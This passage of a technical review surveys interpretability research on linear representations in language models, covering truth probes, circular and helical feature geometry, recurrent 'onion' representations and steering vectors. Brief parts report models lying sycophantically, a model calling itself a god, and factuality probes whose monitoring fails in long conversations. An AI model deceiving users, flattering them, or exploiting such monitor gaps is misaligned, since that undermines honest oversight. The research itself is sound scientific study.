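The expectation-inverted set changes the labels as well as the inputs. Reversing the labels turns an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, so a probe trained on this set still detects literal truth to some extent. A direction that works on every dataset has to rank true statements above false ones under ordinary prompts, and false ones above true ones when the prompt asks for dishonesty. Something in the activation must therefore reverse with the prompt. It could be whether the statement does what the user asked, or a by-product like the XOR of "Alice" and "not" in LLaMA-2-13B, and "truth" is a doubtful name for either.

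### A shared probe without a shared representation

Ying and colleagues take the success of joint training as proof that domain-general directions exist. As a statement about these datasets, this is correct. But a direction can work in several domains without the domains having anything in common. Suppose that truth moves the first entry of the activation in geography and the second entry in chemistry:

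| Domain | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Chemistry | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

A probe trained on geography scores every chemistry statement 0, so its AUROC on chemistry is 0.5. A probe with weights (1, 1) is perfect in both domains, but it only adds two unrelated directions. If truth in history moved a third entry, this probe would fail on history. A probe's success on several datasets is therefore no reason to expect it to succeed on a new one. A better test is to train a probe on all but one dataset, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

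Ying and colleagues looked for shared and separate directions more directly by removing directions from the activations. In one experiment they trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction, trained another on what was left, and so on. The first five directions all had high accuracy across domains. The accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After removing further directions shared by smaller groups of domains (14 or about 22 in total, since the paper's counts differ), they trained probes on single domains. Most of these worked well on their own domain and were near chance on the others.

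In the other experiment, Ying and colleagues used the erasure method from *LEACE* to remove one type of truth at a time, then trained new probes. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types still worked perfectly in their own domains. But these new probes transferred to some of the remaining domains and failed completely on others. They then fitted a simple model of overlapping subspaces to the results, and the largest weights went to subspaces shared by three to six domains.

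The selective failures are good evidence that truth types partly overlap. The other probes' continued accuracy on their own domains is weaker evidence that the types are separate. If the truth directions of two domains were only 20 degrees apart, projecting out one would still leave 34% of the other's length (the sine of 20 degrees), which could be enough for an accurate probe.

These experiments are evidence against both a single truth direction for everything and an entirely separate one for each domain. The spectrum hypothesis allows everything between these extremes, so almost no pattern of transfer could contradict it. A falsifiable version would predict which existing probes will work on a specific new type of statement before anyone tests them on it.

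### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. In these data, the cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, whether or not the probes transferred. Ying and colleagues instead used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weights a and b it is

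cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test dataset. If Σ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. Otherwise the formula gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary, since those can't affect a probe's scores much.

For example, suppose the first entry of the activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes them look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The Mahalanobis cosine is the useful one, because the outputs of both probes depend mainly on the first entry and mostly agree.

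Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine between the transferred probe and the test dataset's own probe explained 98% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores, since its numerator, aᵀΣb, is their covariance. The test dataset's own probe is almost perfect, so its scores closely follow the labels, and a transferred probe whose scores correlate strongly with them must also be mostly right.

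Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, work out why the relation is so nearly a straight line. Let s be the distance between a probe's average score on true and on false examples, divided by the standard deviation of its scores within each class. If the classes are equally common and the scores in each follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the standard deviation within each class set to 1, the total variance of the scores is 1 + s²/4, and their correlation with labels of ±1 is (s/2)/√(1 + s²/4), or s/√(4 + s²). The Mahalanobis cosine approaches this value when the dataset's own probe separates the classes very well. Both quantities level off as s grows, and the two curves nearly cancel:

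| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine | Straight line, 0.5 + cosine/√π |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The relation held at four layers of Llama-3.3-70B, in two smaller models, and for datasets on gender and on general language tasks, with R² always above 0.93. The ordinary cosine did much worse, with R² as low as 0.06. For the original truth datasets, this paper gives the ordinary cosine an R² of 0.44 instead of 0.56. The relation's R² fell to 0.79 when the reference probe was a plain difference of class means.

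The formula can help explain why a probe failed to transfer to a new dataset, but it can't be used to predict the failure, because it requires a second probe trained on labelled data from that dataset. Anyone who has those labels can measure the first probe's AUROC directly. The formula is mainly useful for showing that nearly perpendicular weight vectors are poor evidence that a model stores two features separately.

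### Chat training and steering

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives the base model, and then train it further to act as an assistant, which gives the chat model. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions.

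Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The evidence so far is correlational and depends partly on the probe. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large weights.

They also tested which directions affect the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they added truth directions at layer 15 while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%.

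These effects are small, and the test favoured directions from factual domains because all the questions were factual. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that the general direction is only a sum of specific ones, as in the geography and chemistry example, and that the model uses only the specific ones.

In earlier interventions, narrow directions did not consistently have larger effects than broad ones. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations in LLaMA-2-13B to make the model treat false statements about Spanish words as true, and scored the effect from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Adding negated statements to the training data on cities raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones cut it from 0.71 to 0.26, even though this broader training made the probes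 more accurate.

### Separating the kinds of change

Two datasets usually differ in several ways, so when a probe fails to transfer between them, it is rarely clear which difference mattered. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed one thing at a time. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, and had a language model rewrite each one four ways, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and casual internet prose. They paired each version with a right or wrong answer and tested whether the probe could distinguish the two. The four models they probed had 2 to 8 billion parameters.

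| Change from the training data | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.03 |
| New writing style | 0.10 |
| New exam: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| New exam: MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 0.21 |

The probe's AUROC was only 0.78 to begin with, so a drop of 0.21 leaves it not far above chance. Transfer in the other direction, from MedMCQA to MedQA, reached just 0.61. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA items in the format of MedQA, and the AUROC stayed at 0.56, so format was not the cause. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the exam's writers worded the wrong answers.

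The gap between the style and exam results may be smaller than the table suggests. For each writing style, they reported the layer that scored best on the test questions, but they kept the layer fixed for the new exams. With other ways of choosing the layer, style scores dropped by 0.08 to 0.16. Each probe also had only 800 training examples, again too few to rule out a shared linear probe. Training on all four styles recovered 0.06 of the loss on the three new ones, which suggests that part of the original drop came from the narrow training set.

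This study also shows why a shared direction is not enough for practical use. In one model, the best threshold for calling an answer correct ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style, so a probe could rank answers fairly well in every style and still misclassify many of them with a fixed threshold.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) trained over 2,000 probes on a related feature, whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. Each probe's score runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (it ranks the answers perfectly by reliability). For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the most robust probe scored 0.63 on the kind of data it had been trained on, 0.46 when trained on a range of other datasets, and between 0.26 and 0.35 when the training data differed more. For long answers, its score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less.

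This probe was a small non-linear network, so its failures are not direct evidence about linear decodability. But Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes could still do well when trained and tested on each distribution separately. They conclude that the information is still present in the new data but that its relation to the activations changes. Here too, separate probes work without successful transfer, which leaves open whether joint training would find a shared probe.

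The labels mattered as much as the datasets. Several automatic methods can judge whether a long answer is correct. When Stacey and colleagues used one of them, AlignScore, for both the training and test labels, a probe scored 0.39 on biomedical questions. When another language model supplied the training labels and AlignScore the test labels, the score on the same dataset was −0.08. Two studies of "correctness" may therefore concern different features, as colour and ownership were for Othello discs.

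### Changes within a conversation

An evaluation distribution has to cover any conversation before a statement, as well as the wording around it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. For each question, they supplied either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer and read the activation at that word. They then subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score and summed the differences over all the questions. A negative total means that the probe scores non-factual answers higher than factual ones on average.

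Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange in which the user says it is "opposite day" and the model gives two reversed answers. With no earlier conversation, the probe cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers. After the exchange, it ranked the non-factual answers higher. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. They point out that such a probe may detect which answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the factual one.

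They therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the new probe had to find a direction that did not reverse with the instruction. Throughout two long conversations, this probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but it reversed on questions related to the conversation's topic. In a conversation about the model's consciousness, the probe at first rated "No" as the more factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but it rated "Yes" higher as the conversation went on. In the other conversation, the model claimed spiritual powers and finally called itself a god.

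The reversals appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as factuality could be decoded reliably, and persisted in later layers. Replaying a conversation written by another model had a similar effect, but a science fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be taking on a role that the conversation suggests, so that the direction reflects what is true for that role.

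These results refute the claim that the probe's direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation, but some other direction might. Training on opposite day fixed the probe's failure there, so the corresponding test here would be to train a probe on topic-related questions from many points in many conversations and then try it on new conversations. Until someone finds such a direction, a monitor that relies on a factuality probe could fail in long conversations even if the probe still scores well on general questions. Steering has the same weakness, since Lampinen and colleagues report that moving activations along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

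## Studies that find circles, rings and curves

Some studies look at the shape that a feature's values form in activation space, instead of asking only whether a probe can read them. Several found circles or curves where the hypothesis seems to predict a single direction. These findings are the standard counterexamples, but they bear on three different claims:

- Every feature is a one-dimensional direction.
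- Every feature has its own linear subspace, which may be a line, a plane or something larger.
- A linear function can recover one particular feature, as the formation clause of Definition 4 requires.

### Days and months on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known circles in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They reasoned that a sparse autoencoder is likely to reproduce a circle with many dictionary directions that point to different parts of it, because its training penalises using several directions at once. They therefore grouped dictionary directions with high cosine similarity and examined the part of the activation that each group reproduced. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. They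 also found circles for days and months in layer 8 of Mistral 7B.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, while Llama answered 29 and 143 correctly. They then fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activation at "Monday" to a point on a circle. They moved that point to another day's position and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day.

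The fitted map alone would be weak evidence of a circle. Even if the seven days were arranged randomly in five dimensions, a linear map could account for about five sixths of the variance in the circle's coordinates. For twelve months the share is five elevenths. The intervention is a harder test because it keeps only the two fitted dimensions. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 weekday and 10 month questions right, about as many as it would by guessing. A model can therefore have a circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

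### One circle, several results

Suppose the days of the week are numbered from 0 to 6 and the activation for day k is the point x = cos(2πk/7), y = sin(2πk/7). A seven-way linear classifier can give day j the score x·cos(2πj/7) + y·sin(2πj/7), which equals cos(2π(k − j)/7). The correct day scores 1 and its neighbours, the next highest, score 0.62, so the classifier classifies every day correctly. A linear map also recovers x and y exactly, since they are the activation's coordinates.

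The number k is different. The best linear fit is 3 − x − 2.08y:

| Day number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

Over the seven days, x and y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of ½, so the fitted values have a variance of (1² + 2.08²)/2 = 2.66. The numbers 0 to 6 have a variance of 4, so R² is 2.66/4, or about 0.66. The fit is worst at days 0 and 6, which are neighbours on the circle but at opposite ends of the numbering.

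Whether the same seven points pass the formation clause thus depends on the feature specification:

| Feature | Best linear result |
|---|---|
| Name of the day | 100% accuracy |
| Coordinates on the circle | R² of 1 |
| Number from 0 to 6 | R² of 0.66 |
| Weekend or not | 100% accuracy |
| Monday, Wednesday or Friday, or not | 71% accuracy (57% for always answering "no") |

When the days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can separate a run of neighbouring days from the rest, but not alternating days. By Cover's formula, a line can produce 44 of the 128 possible ways to divide the seven days into two groups.

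These results apply to a model only if it represents the days in that plane alone. Seven points can span six dimensions. Adding a second pair of coordinates that goes round twice a week raises the R² for k to 0.87, and a third pair that goes round three times raises it to 1. Real models seem to use extra dimensions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the Mistral circles in three dimensions and found that the circles also bend through the third. They suggest this happens because a curve that bends through more dimensions lets a later layer compute more functions of the feature linearly.

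### When is a plane one feature?

A circle counts against one-dimensional features only if it is a single feature and not two coordinates with a direction each. Engels and colleagues therefore define what it takes for a feature to be irreducible. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that meet either of these conditions:

- **Separable.** The two groups are statistically independent. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
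- **Mixture.** Part of the distribution lies in a lower-dimensional slice and the rest lies outside it, so the two parts never occur together. Their example is dog breeds, where each breed has an axis of its own.

Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index measures how much information the two groups of coordinates still share after the rotation that minimizes it (their mutual information). The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits in a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. Engels and colleagues chose these three groups by eye, so the ranking shows that the scores agree with their judgment. They acknowledge that the definition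 is purely statistical and doesn't cover how the model uses the feature.

The strict definition of an irreducible feature, which must be neither separable nor a mixture, is hard to apply to weekdays. On an ideal circle, x and y are not independent, so the feature is not separable. But a line through two of the seven weekday points leaves out the other five, which makes the feature a mixture. The same is true of any finite set of points in a plane. Engels and colleagues state the definition for continuous distributions, so whether weekdays are irreducible depends on whether the feature also takes values between the seven points.

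Olah reached a similar test in the Anthropic update that separates one-dimensional features from mathematically linear ones. He calls the two parts of mathematical linearity "Composition as Addition" (feature vectors add, which works if they are nearly at right angles) and "Intensity as Scaling" (a stronger feature has a longer vector). A circle around the origin can have both properties, with the angle giving the day and the radius giving the intensity. Each day then lies on its own ray from the origin, so a probe for "Monday" still finds a direction.

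Engels and colleagues accept this distinction. They call their circles linear in the sense that a low-dimensional subspace contains them, and they changed the end of their paper's title from "Are Linear" to "Are One-Dimensionally Linear". The circles are therefore not evidence against the claim that every feature has its own linear subspace.

Olah adds that any multidimensional feature can probably also be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. He would prefer the multidimensional description if the representation were continuous, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had tried something close to this in layer 30 of Mistral and found that "very early on Tuesday" lay nearer to Monday than "very late on Tuesday" did.

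### A ring or seven spokes

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested continuity much more thoroughly, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations of the seven days and moved the activation along it in equal steps. When they did this at layer 2, the later layers and the output hardly changed near a weekday but changed quickly between two weekdays. The change was smoother when they did it at layer 28, close to the output. An earlier study steered at that layer and found that behaviour changed smoothly, but this does not show that the model represents anything between the days.

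They then looked for inputs that belong between the days. Clock times shifted the activation towards the neighbouring day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same length along a direction outside the ring moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore seems to store the time of day mostly outside the ring.

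When a prompt was more ambiguous between two days, the activation stayed near one day's ray and moved towards the centre, rather than into the gap between the rays. At an even split, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than for an unambiguous prompt. This is what "Intensity as Scaling" predicts for seven separate one-dimensional features.

In web text, activations for the same weekday were widely scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which moved all seven days by roughly the same vector. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven clusters remained. "Composition as Addition" predicts such a common shift.

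The circle of weekdays, the most famous counterexample to one-dimensional features, may therefore consist of seven directions. They would be unusual because the directions for neighbouring days are far from perpendicular. But a text usually refers to one day at a time, so the model only has to find the strongest direction. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model uses.

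### Where circles come from

A circle can arise without any need for arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. The basic patterns in a table of these frequencies are sines and cosines. If the frequency falls smoothly with the interval, the strongest varying patterns are the sine and cosine that complete one cycle a year. Word vectors that preserve these patterns place the months on a circle. The geometry remained even when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, such as those of musical chords, where it predicts the circle of fifths.

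A model may therefore have a circle of months simply because of how people write about months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied what Llama-3.1-8B does when someone asks for the month six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than going six steps round the circle. It does the addition with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, which relies on patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12.

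Engels and colleagues can still be right that later layers use the circle. When they changed the point on the circle in the closely related Llama 3 8B, the answer changed, so those layers do read the month from that plane. But their experiment did not show what the model does with the month afterwards.

### Curves that preserve distances

Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two of them, such as the number of days between two dates. The activations that represent these values form a manifold, which for the features here is a curve or loop. Their first hypothesis is that values and points on the manifold correspond one to one, without jumps. The second is that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two representations depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows.

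From this they prove that lengths along the manifold are proportional to distances between values. Suppose the vectors for two values a distance d apart have length 1 and cosine similarity g(d²), with g(0) = 1. The squared distance between the vectors is then 2 − 2g(d²), which for small d is about −2g′(0)d². Each small step along the manifold is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step between the values. The same ratio holds for longer paths, because their lengths are sums of small steps.

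Modell and colleagues tested this on dates and colours in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, and on years in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For dates, the two kinds of length had a correlation of 0.97, while the fit for colours was weaker. The years lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart for the distances to match. When the researchers instead measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, the correlation rose to 0.99.

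Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the first one had failed, much as the Othello researchers replaced colour with ownership. But it does lead to a new prediction, that the distances in a model released in 2025 should follow the logarithm of the time before about 2025. They made no interventions, so their results concern only the shape of the representation.

Their general version of the hypothesis states that every activation is a sum of vectors, one from the subspace of each feature that is present. This is hard to refute because a subspace can have any number of dimensions, so a single "feature" whose subspace is the entire activation space would satisfy it for any network. Engels and colleagues' version avoids this by requiring many sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

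### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a linear function of a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-2 term distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, and the period-10 terms give the last digit. A single period would make the shape a helix, and the four periods used here give four circles that share one straight axis.

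The researchers tested whether the models use the helix by changing one number in a sum, then replacing the new number's activation with the helix's approximation of the original number's activation. They measured how much this raised the original answer's score.

| Replacement (GPT-J, addition) | Increase in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| Full original activation | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine terms | 7.21 |
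| Circles without the straight axis | 6.83 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial, nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result does not come merely from having many terms. The helix is a less complete description outside addition. It did worse than principal components on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

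The helix is poor evidence that non-linear shapes belong to the last layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found it at the output of the first layer, and in GPT-J the helix for the answer forms around the middle of the network. Lee and colleagues, however, list it as a finding about the final layer, which makes it look like an example of the layer puzzle.

Because the number a is itself one of the helix's terms, one linear probe can read it directly and another can read whether it is even. The helix is consistent with earlier evidence that language models encode the value of numbers linearly. It is evidence only against the claim that numbers are represented by a single direction. A defender of the hypothesis could still call size, parity and last digit separate features. They don't count as separate under the definition of irreducibility, because a number's exact size determines its parity and last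 digit, but a later layer might well use them separately.

### Position stored as size

The third counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. Networks of every size, from 48 to 1,024 dimensions, repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly.

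Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. They tried to change one or more symbols by replacing the contents of the corresponding subspaces. This failed in the small networks, as did a version with a subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols. They noticed that the small networks let in less and less of each new symbol, and concluded that a symbol's vector has the same direction wherever the symbol occurs, while its length encodes the position. They call this an onion representation because the network has to remove the symbol with the longest vector, like an outer layer, before it can read the next. To test the idea, they subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's, both scaled for the position.

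| Share of edits that worked | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace for each pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled vector (onion) | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The scaled edit's success in the last row is weak evidence for onions by itself, because that edit also works in large networks that do have separate subspaces. The case for onions depends on the other two edits failing in the small networks. Linear probes and ordinary non-linear probes also failed to decode the whole sequence from the 64-dimensional state, while a probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time was about 98% accurate.

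A toy version shows why a linear probe fails. Let each of two symbols be +1 or −1, and let the state be the first symbol plus half the second:

| First symbol | Second symbol | State |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.5 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.5 |

The sign of the state gives the first symbol. The second symbol alternates between +1 and −1 as the state falls, so no single threshold can classify more than three of the four cases correctly. Reading the second symbol requires identifying the first and subtracting it from the state. The state is an exact sum, and subtracting 1 from it always changes a second symbol of +1 to −1. An additive representation that responds perfectly to steering can therefore fail the test of linear decodability.

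### Which claims the cases refute

| Case | Every feature is one direction | Every feature has its own subspace | This feature is linearly decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | Refuted if the circle is one feature, which is in doubt for days | Not refuted | Names: not refuted. Day number: fails if only the plane is available |
| Years, dates and colours | Refuted if each curve is one feature | Not refuted | Not refuted |
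| Numbers | Refuted if the helix is one feature | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| Symbols in small recurrent networks | Refuted | Refuted | Refuted for the whole sequence |

To accommodate the circles, defenders of the hypothesis only have to allow planes as well as lines. Researchers can keep their linear tools, but probes need two outputs instead of one, and interventions need to act on a plane instead of a direction.

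No such change accommodates the onion, the only one of these cases that is nonlinear in Olah's sense. A larger subspace doesn't help, because all positions share the same one. The onion also violates "Intensity as Scaling", because shrinking a symbol's vector moves the symbol to a later position instead of weakening it. The representation is still a sum of vectors, as in the 2022 formulation, but a direction no longer identifies a feature.

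This failure has so far been shown only in very small networks. Separate subspaces would need directions for 270 combinations of symbol and position in 48 or 64 dimensions, while an onion representation needs only 30 directions. The largest networks had room for separate subspaces and used them. Onion representations also suit only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since they too store many features in relatively few dimensions, but did not test this. The result refutes the hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it could still hold for large language models.

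## Intervention experiments and the model's use of a representation

A network can carry information that its later layers don't use. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for positive film reviews and −1 for negative ones, and the second is 0 for every review. The next layer passes on only the second number. A probe on the first number classifies every review correctly, so the formation clause of Definition 4 holds with no error. But changing the first number can't affect the output, so the network doesn't use it.

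Many directions in a transformer's MLP activations have no effect on its output. The MLP in each layer computes a vector of neuron values and multiplies it by a matrix W to get what it adds to the residual stream. If a direction v satisfies Wv = 0, changing the neuron values along v doesn't change what the MLP adds. The neuron vector is usually four times as long as the residual stream, so these directions span at least three quarters of the neuron vector's dimensions.

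It is harder to show that a real model doesn't use some information it represents. BERT, an older language model, fills in missing words, such as the verb in "the boy with the keys ___ the door". In English, only the subject ("boy") determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Yet *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) also decoded whether the other noun ("keys") was singular or plural from BERT's final activation at the blank, with 88.4% accuracy. BERT doesn't need this information to choose the verb, but the nearer noun might still influence the choice, and only an intervention can show whether it does.

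### Adding a direction

The simplest intervention is steering. A common recipe starts from n questions x, each with an answer y₊ that shows the behaviour of interest and an answer y₋ that doesn't. Let a(x, y) be the residual stream at a chosen layer when the model reads answer y. The steering vector is the average difference

v = (1/n) Σ [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)],

and the researcher replaces the activation a with a + λv during a new run. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ should suppress the behaviour.

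In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this recipe on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most concerned traits or opinions that a model might express, and one concerned truthful answers to misleading questions. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at layer 21, with seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. At each value they subtracted the negative answer's score (logit) from the positive answer's. The steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these seven differences, so it is 2 if the difference rises by 2 whenever λ rises by 1.

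Earlier studies had mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues calculated the slope for each question and found a wide spread in every set. In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half the questions, meaning that the vector pushed the model the wrong way. An average can hide this: if the slope is 2 for 60% of questions and −1 for the other 40%, the average is still positive, at 0.8.

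Some of the spread came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the positive answer was labelled A or B, so the average difference should not have favoured either letter. Still, the vectors worked better when the positive answer was labelled A in some sets, and when it was labelled B in others. In sets with yes-or-no answers, they often worked better when the positive answer was "Yes".

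These results refute any claim that the vector increases the behaviour on, for example, 90% of questions in those sets. They don't show that the model represents the behaviours non-linearly. Tan and colleagues mention two other explanations. The sets may be too small or of too low quality, or what people regard as one behaviour may be several for the model. Steerability in the two models had a rank correlation of 0.77, so a large part of the variation comes from the questions rather than from either model.

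Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and applied vectors from the original prompts. Sets that were easy to steer under the original prompts tended to remain easy to steer with the added instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. They argue that such transfer is the more important test of the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts a direction that works everywhere, but any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region, so a vector that works on very similar prompts is weak evidence.

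*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a steering vector will be. One is how well the positive and negative activations separate. The other is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and the steering vector. In the toy network with "king" and "queen", every difference is (−1, 2), so the directional agreement is 1.

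Suppose a model represents the weekdays as evenly spaced points on a circle, and a researcher wants a single vector that moves each day to the next. The seven differences between consecutive days sum to zero, so their average is the zero vector, and adding it changes nothing. Rotating the activation by a seventh of a turn, however, would move every day to the next. When no added vector works, an intervention along a curve may still succeed, so the failure refutes only the claim that adding a single vector can make the change.

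### Swapping a learned subspace

Steering requires the researcher to choose a strength. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, takes the strength from a second input. The model processes a base input and a source input, and the researcher copies part of the source's activation into the base run. Lee and colleagues write the new activation as

h_new = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_b + Π R h_s].

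The terms are:

- h_b and h_s, the activations for the base and source inputs at the same representation location.
- R, a learned orthogonal matrix, which changes the coordinates but preserves all lengths and angles.
- Π, a matrix that keeps k of the new coordinates and sets the others to zero. The researcher chooses k in advance.
- I − Π, where I is the identity matrix, which keeps the coordinates that Π discards.
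- Rᵀ, the transpose of R, which restores the original coordinates.

The formula takes k coordinates from the source and the rest from the base. If k is 1, it reduces to h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v, where v is a unit vector along the learned direction.

In the toy network, let "king" (4, 2) be the base, "woman" (0, 3) the source, and v the gender direction (−1, 2) divided by its length, √5. The source scores 6/√5 on v and the base scores 0, so the new activation is (4, 2) + (6/5)(−1, 2) = (2.8, 4.4). This is close to "queen" (3, 4) but overshoots it by a fifth of the step from "king" to "queen". The royalty direction (3, 1) is not perpendicular to the gender direction, so the swap also removes a little royalty. Using "queen" as the source would give exactly (3, 4).

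To find R, the researcher writes down an algorithm that the model might follow, such as "determine the review's sentiment, then choose a matching adjective". If the base review is positive and the source review is negative, swapping in the source's sentiment should make the model choose "dreadful". Training adjusts R, with the model's weights fixed, to make the model's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which they match.

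### Can the swap create the effect it measures?

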